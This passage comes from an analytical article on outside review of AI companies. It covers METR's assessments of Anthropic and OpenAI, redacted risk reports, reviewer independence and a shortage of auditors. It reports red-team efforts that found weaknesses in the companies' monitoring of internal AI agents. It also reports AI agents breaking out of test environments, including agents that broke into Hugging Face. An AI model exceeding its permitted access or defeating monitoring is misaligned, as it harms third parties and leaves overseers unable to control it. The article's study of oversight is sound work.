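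METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Its absence therefore matters more than if it had all pointed the same way, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company in the United Kingdom and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company was still assessing the trade-off. One advantage of the banking model over voluntary access is that government supervisors have a legal right to the data and could check it without publishing it.

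### What the reviewers found that a checklist would miss

The most practical findings came from attacks on working safeguards. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. Checking only whether these companies monitored their agents would not have revealed these problems.

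METR also evaluates arguments more critically than a checklist allows. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and broad questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The February report would still have satisfied a rule that only required a published risk assessment.

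But outside reviewers can also miss things. When METR published its May review, two of Anthropic's four break-ins during testing had already happened, and nobody had noticed them. METR had attacked the monitoring of internal agents, not the test environments built by the outside firm. On 26 June, METR also published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

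The second case supports the move to deeper access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's controls and how it responds to warnings, and an outsider who tests a finished model shortly before launch sees little of either.

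### Whether review creates paperwork of its own

Outside review takes company staff time. Anthropic has to gather records, answer questions, prepare private and public versions of its Risk Report, and decide what to redact. It once said that a collaboration with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its staff. At OpenAI, the rule about confirming employees' statements adds a task that protects the company's confidentiality but does little to make its models safer.

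Some of this preparation is useful, though, even when it looks like paperwork. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found the company's fourth break-in, a serious accident, when they came across overlooked test records while assembling material for METR. METR did not discover the break-in itself, and Anthropic might have found it eventually without this work.

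What a reviewer examines largely determines whether the review directs effort to what matters. The November assessment took METR about 27 staff-weeks, compared with three for the attack on Anthropic's monitoring. The longer project was worth doing because outsiders had no other independent estimate of how fast Anthropic was moving. But the attacks seem to do more to reduce risk directly for each week of work, since they give engineers specific weaknesses to fix. If METR spends a great deal of time checking whether long documents are well argued, it could have little left for testing the safeguards they describe.

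A reviewer can switch subjects when one stops being useful, which is the advantage Shah hoped for. This flexibility is limited at OpenAI because the company agrees the scope in advance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the approach "may not amount to much" if reviewers lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. METR's criticism in October did not oblige Anthropic to delay a model or strengthen its monitoring.

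### Independence and the shortage of reviewers

Anthropic says evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it. METR took no payment for the November assessment. It says it is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. It does accept free use of the companies' models for evaluations, research and engineering.

Gyges thinks METR is still far too close to Anthropic. AI companies give METR free tokens, which are the main product they sell and which METR would otherwise have to pay for. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

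The objection about funding is less direct. METR grew out of an organisation that received money from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky once led that foundation, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has mostly ended the connection, but Gyges points to $10 million it recently received from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects that the foundation expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

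METR's published work is some evidence against the claim that these ties prevent criticism. It called one Anthropic report inadequately supported, judged another "far from adequate" on misalignment, and said publicly that the company had removed most of its best evidence. Outsiders can't know whether reviewers with no friends at Anthropic would have been harsher. METR also has a reason to be careful, since it needs companies to keep inviting it in. Expelling a critic it had publicly welcomed would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but the company could quietly decline to renew the arrangement.

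Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI looks more like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well improve safety, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

There are also too few qualified reviewers. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, who doubts that more than a small fraction work directly on evaluations. It now has to staff projects at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which employs thousands. In August METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, but experienced reviewers take time to find and train. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, emphasised that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

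Reviewers must also protect what they see. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the incidents illustrate Shah's worry about outsiders' security. Working on a company's own equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, should reduce this risk.

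The shortage of qualified auditors is about to get worse, because all six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. The accord sets no common standard of competence, so a company that can't find a qualified auditor in time could meet the deadline by hiring an unqualified one.
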